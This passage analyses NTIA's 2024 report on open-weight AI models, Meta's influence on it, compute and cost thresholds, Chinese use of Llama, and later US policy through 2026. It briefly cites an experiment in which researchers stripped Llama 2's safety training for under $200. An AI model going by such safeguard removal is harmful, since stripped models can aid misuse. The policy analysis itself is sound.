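None of them reaches the threshold. Even Llama 3.1 405B used less than half the required training compute. Evo, the model that worried the biosecurity experts, also falls well short of the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models.

NTIA used two of Meta's Llama models to show how quickly numerical limits go out of date. Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several tests, although it was too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use model. This is a strong argument against limits based on parameter count but a weaker one against limits based on compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, so training the two took similar amounts of compute.

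DeepSeek-V3 is a better argument against relying on compute. DeepSeek reports that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question, which is a large part of how reasoning models such as R1 improve their results.

Compute still has a practical advantage because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. NTIA accepted compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, provided the government also considered factors such as training data and measured abilities. It also noted that as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year, but a lower one may cover too many developers to be enforceable.

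OpenAI suggested a threshold based on cost instead. Developers would check for catastrophic risks when a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and cheaper models would be exempt. This threshold could also miss capable models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

Researchers could check any such cutoff by running the same dangerous-capability tests on many models and comparing the results with the compute each one used. If models far below the cutoff regularly scored as well as those above it, it would be little use even as a filter.

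### Who gains abroad?

Meta warned that restrictions would give other countries the lead. Withers disagreed, arguing that published weights do not favour the country that publishes them, because anyone can use them and the country with weaker models gains most. American export controls limit the advanced chips that China can buy, but a Chinese laboratory can download a model that it might not have the chips to train.

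He added that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own models, which performed similarly, and NTIA repeated the point. This is weaker evidence for restricting weights than it looks, because a developer can copy an architecture from a published paper and train its own weights. Withers acknowledged that architectures and training methods can matter for longer than weights do. A more direct use of Llama's weights came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models it had made by fine-tuning Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

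Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called the use unauthorized. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US defence and national security agencies use Llama.

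Meta was probably right that the old model made little difference, since the published work described research and not a weapon in service. But the case shows that a licence cannot keep a model from a foreign army, and that outsiders can learn little about such uses. They learned of these because the researchers published papers.

Meanwhile, Chinese open models gained ground on American ones. In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, reported in November 2025, found that over the previous year Chinese developers had accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models and American developers for 15.8%. In October 2026 even Muse Spark Open trailed the best Chinese models.

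Meta had predicted that American restrictions would lead to something like this, but it happened without them. This shows that leaving developers free to publish was not enough to keep the lead, though it does not prove Meta wrong, because restrictions might have brought the change sooner. Meta's argument remains popular with American companies. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter saying that people would judge American leadership by whether the country built a strong open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model.

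The change also weakens the case for restricting most American open models. Withers had suggested that the United States might encourage the release of models at or slightly above the Chinese level and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. By that reasoning, publishing Muse Spark Open gave Chinese laboratories little they did not already have. The same reasoning would still be a case against publishing a model well ahead of any Chinese one.

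To settle who gains, researchers would need to know what people abroad build on each country's models, and whether they would otherwise have used a closed American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Download counts don't measure either of these. They also don't measure how much a foreign military saves by starting from someone else's weights, which matters most for security.

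## What NTIA decided, and how far Meta shaped it

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights now or ruling out restrictions later. Meta had argued for the first of these conclusions, but the second meant that its future models could still face the kind of control it had warned against.

NTIA sounded more favorable to open models in its publicity than in its report. In a fact sheet released the same day, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". But it advised against restrictions only for "currently available systems", which gave no assurance to a company planning to release a more powerful model.

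### The three options

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring models closely enough to act if they became dangerous.

Restrictions could have meant a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, or a staged release in which the developer gradually widens access. NTIA thought restrictions might keep models trained on biological data from people who would misuse them, and make it harder for rival countries to build on American work. But they would slow safety research and might push investment abroad, and they would achieve little if developers in other countries published similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

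Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would burden developers least, but NTIA objected that the government would struggle to understand or prepare for new risks under this approach.

NTIA chose monitoring, while warning that it would be expensive and could burden small companies. It proposed three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would study the risks, support outside researchers, and encourage or sometimes require audits. It would also decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.
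2. **Evaluate the evidence.** For each risk, experts would choose warning signs, such as a particular ability in a model, and set a threshold for each sign.
3. **Act if a risk crosses its threshold.** The government could restrict access to a model, require a licence before release, or do something that leaves the model alone, such as controlling dangerous materials.

Crossing a threshold would not trigger a restriction automatically. NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

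NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might reveal a model's dangers only after its release, when nobody can recall it. It proposed testing closed models, because open ones usually gain the same abilities later, after an interval it called the "policymaking runway".

This works only while the most capable models are closed and open models trail them by long enough for the government to act. By late 2025, estimates of that gap ranged from about three to eight months, which is very little time to write a regulation. NTIA's advice also depended on the government being able to monitor the risks and respond to them effectively, and NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of them.

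### How a threshold might work

In an appendix, NTIA sketched how an agency might handle the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. The agency would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate to none. It would also ask how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. A table gives possible responses for each combination of answers.

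The table lists two possible responses if testers find that someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon with materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions. One is to restrict access to certain models, and the other is to restrict the materials.

If the government licensed the buyers and sellers of those materials, the same person would face a heavily regulated supplier, and the response in the table is to do nothing more. But if a later model could guide a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree, the only response left in the table would be to restrict access to models, presumably because the materials would already be tightly controlled.

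Restricting weights therefore remains an option, but not the first resort. NTIA offered the table as an illustration and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. The table doesn't include a comparison between an open model and a closed one, or weights already in circulation, so an agency would have to assess marginal risk separately.

### Which risks counted

NTIA counted a risk or benefit of future open models as marginal only if it exceeded that of closed models, of smaller models and other technology, and of weights already public. Meta had asked for only two comparisons, with closed models and with "preexisting technologies", a phrase that could include older open models. NTIA listed already public weights separately, which made new restrictions harder to justify than under Meta's formula.

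The comparison with smaller models resembles a comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT told NTIA to consider smaller models that carry similar risks, because their spread would be much harder to control.

NTIA did not apply this comparison consistently. It called fake sexual images a marginal risk of open models, but under its own conditions, a harm that small models already create should not count as marginal. NTIA explained that it was extrapolating from small models to large ones. That was sensible, since ignoring the best-documented harm would have been worse, but the need to extrapolate suggests that the conditions were too strict.

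### Meta's requests and NTIA's answers

Meta ended its submission with seven recommendations. The table compares them with NTIA's report.

| Meta's recommendation | Result | What NTIA recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize restrictions on open models | Partly adopted | No restrictions now, but keep the option |
| Weigh benefits against marginal risks, and focus on responsible development of all models | Adopted | Assess marginal risk, and manage the risks of open and closed models |
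| Fund work under the executive order, especially the US AI Safety Institute | Partly adopted | More staff, research and expertise, but no specific request for the institute |
| Speed up the institute's work and sign agreements with its foreign counterparts | Partly adopted | International cooperation in general |
| Support bipartisan AI legislation based on common standards | Not addressed | Mentions Congress as a possible source of power to restrict models |
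| Put open models at the centre of foreign and trade policy | Partly adopted | Lead diplomacy on open models, with no trade proposal |
| Protect American companies from unfair treatment and forced technology transfer abroad | Not addressed | Nothing comparable |

NTIA rejected none of the seven outright, but the list understates their disagreement because Meta made its sharper objections elsewhere. Meta had said the government should not "implement hard law at this time" and should instead build agreement around voluntary commitments and industry frameworks. NTIA wanted the government to require audits where it had the authority and saw a need. NTIA mainly had advanced closed models in mind, so the burden would have fallen first on companies such as OpenAI, and on Meta for any advanced model it kept private.

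Meta and NTIA also disagreed about the gap between open and closed models. Meta had said that no general estimate was possible, but NTIA recommended that the government measure the gap continually.

Meta and NTIA agreed more about remedies. Meta wanted rules to focus on how people use models. NTIA wrote that the most effective protection would often be downstream of the model, such as better filters for targeted phishing emails. Meta had recommended the same kind of defence in its one worked example of marginal risk.

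### Did Meta persuade NTIA?

The endnotes give little sign that Meta shaped NTIA's decision. NTIA cited Meta's comment in only two of its 286 endnotes. One quotes 17 commenters, including Meta, who supported looking at marginal risk. The other cites Meta as a dissenter on estimating the gap. CDT's comment appears in 12 endnotes, RAND's in nine and Hugging Face's in eight. The paper on marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues appears in 15.

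Endnotes are an imperfect measure of influence, because an agency can take an idea from a company and cite a professor for it instead. The count also misses indirect influence. Joelle Pineau of Meta co-wrote the Kapoor paper and was vice-chair of the board of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits whose comment NTIA cited. Neither role shows that she steered what those groups told NTIA.

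NTIA's advice on remedies shows why its agreement with Meta is weak evidence of Meta's influence. NTIA makes the same point as Meta about protection downstream of the model, but its endnote cites an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published six days before Meta filed its comment.

Meta's influence is more plausible on foreign policy. NTIA wrote that free American models might discourage other countries from building their own and help the United States set global norms for AI. Meta had argued much the same, and NTIA cited nobody in that passage. But the executive order also required NTIA to consult the State Department, which had its own diplomatic interests and could have made the same argument.

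NTIA's conclusion has several other explanations. The simplest is that commenters broadly agreed on marginal risk, including critics of Meta's position such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Without Meta's comment, NTIA would still have had 16 others to quote in that endnote.

Other parts of the government were also sympathetic to open models. The cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent its response in May 2024, and NTIA repeated CISA's distinction between harms that the people deploying a model intend and harms they would want to avoid. On 10 July, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wrote that open weights could increase innovation and reduce costs. NTIA quoted them, but their statement came only 20 days before the report, so it probably reinforced a conclusion NTIA had already reached.

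NTIA's own history also explains much of its decision. It said its advice followed "longstanding U.S. government policies" in favour of wide access to digital technology. Its support for compulsory audits, which Meta did not share, came from an NTIA report on AI accountability published in the same month as Meta's comment. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, told the Associated Press that the new report took a more balanced view than the talk of danger common a year earlier.

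Meta probably had more influence through Llama than through its comment. NTIA used Llama as evidence of both the benefits and the risks of open weights. Llama 2 had helped researchers study how to train models with human feedback. But NTIA also cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

NTIA also had reservations about Meta's account of competition. It warned that a company might publish a model to gain an early lead and then push out competitors, and the endnotes to that passage cite news reports about Llama 2. It pointed out that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in one year. The proposed national AI research resource, which would give academics computing power, would receive $2.6 billion over six years.

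Llama mattered mainly because its weights were already public and NTIA's analysis used existing weights as a point of comparison. Meta could therefore affect the decision without persuading anyone at NTIA.

This judgement rests on public documents, and evidence of private persuasion could change it. NTIA held two public events and consulted widely beyond the written comments. Federal law requires companies to report which issues they lobby on and which agencies they contact, but not what they say. A filing that named NTIA would therefore show little more than that Meta had contacted the agency. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a meeting with Meta, or an email from an official explaining the change.

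### What became of the report

In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule consistent with NTIA's advice. It controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones, which follows the same logic as NTIA's comparison with weights already in circulation.

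President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day in office, and in May his Commerce Department said it would rescind the export rule. NTIA's report was never legally binding, but the revocation ended developers' duty to report their safety tests, which NTIA had listed among the evidence for its monitoring.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was closer to Meta's position than NTIA's report had been. The plan encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards, and let developers choose between open and closed release. It assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

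The government built parts of the monitoring system. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. In 2025 its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared a DeepSeek model with leading American ones, which is close to the measurement of the gap that NTIA wanted. But the government does not appear to have published a list of open-model risks with a threshold for each. Without one, developers cannot know in advance which test results might lead to a restriction.

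By 2026 the government was paying more attention to advanced models before release, but mainly to closed ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that in June President Trump signed an order allowing the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies its plan for the reviews. Citing sources in the American press, Xinhua reported that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

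The White House's AI vetting plan exempted American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exempt models as cheaper, which may explain why officials were less worried about them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

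Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of using them as an early warning. But NTIA also wanted some models tested before their developers published the weights, because a later test could not prevent the release. The reported plan does not include such tests. Under that plan, Meta could publish Muse Spark Open in October without a government review, while a rival's similar closed model might face one if it was good enough at hacking. A company that wanted to avoid review would therefore have a reason to publish its weights.

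The exemption reflected tolerance more than active support. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI. Restrictions also remained under discussion outside government, where Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still reduce the risks of open models if the government applied them at the right points.

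The exemption may not last, either. Xinhua reported that open models might need a review later if their abilities advanced sharply. This resembles NTIA's plan to act when a risk crosses a threshold, but the threshold for the review Xinhua described is not public. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.
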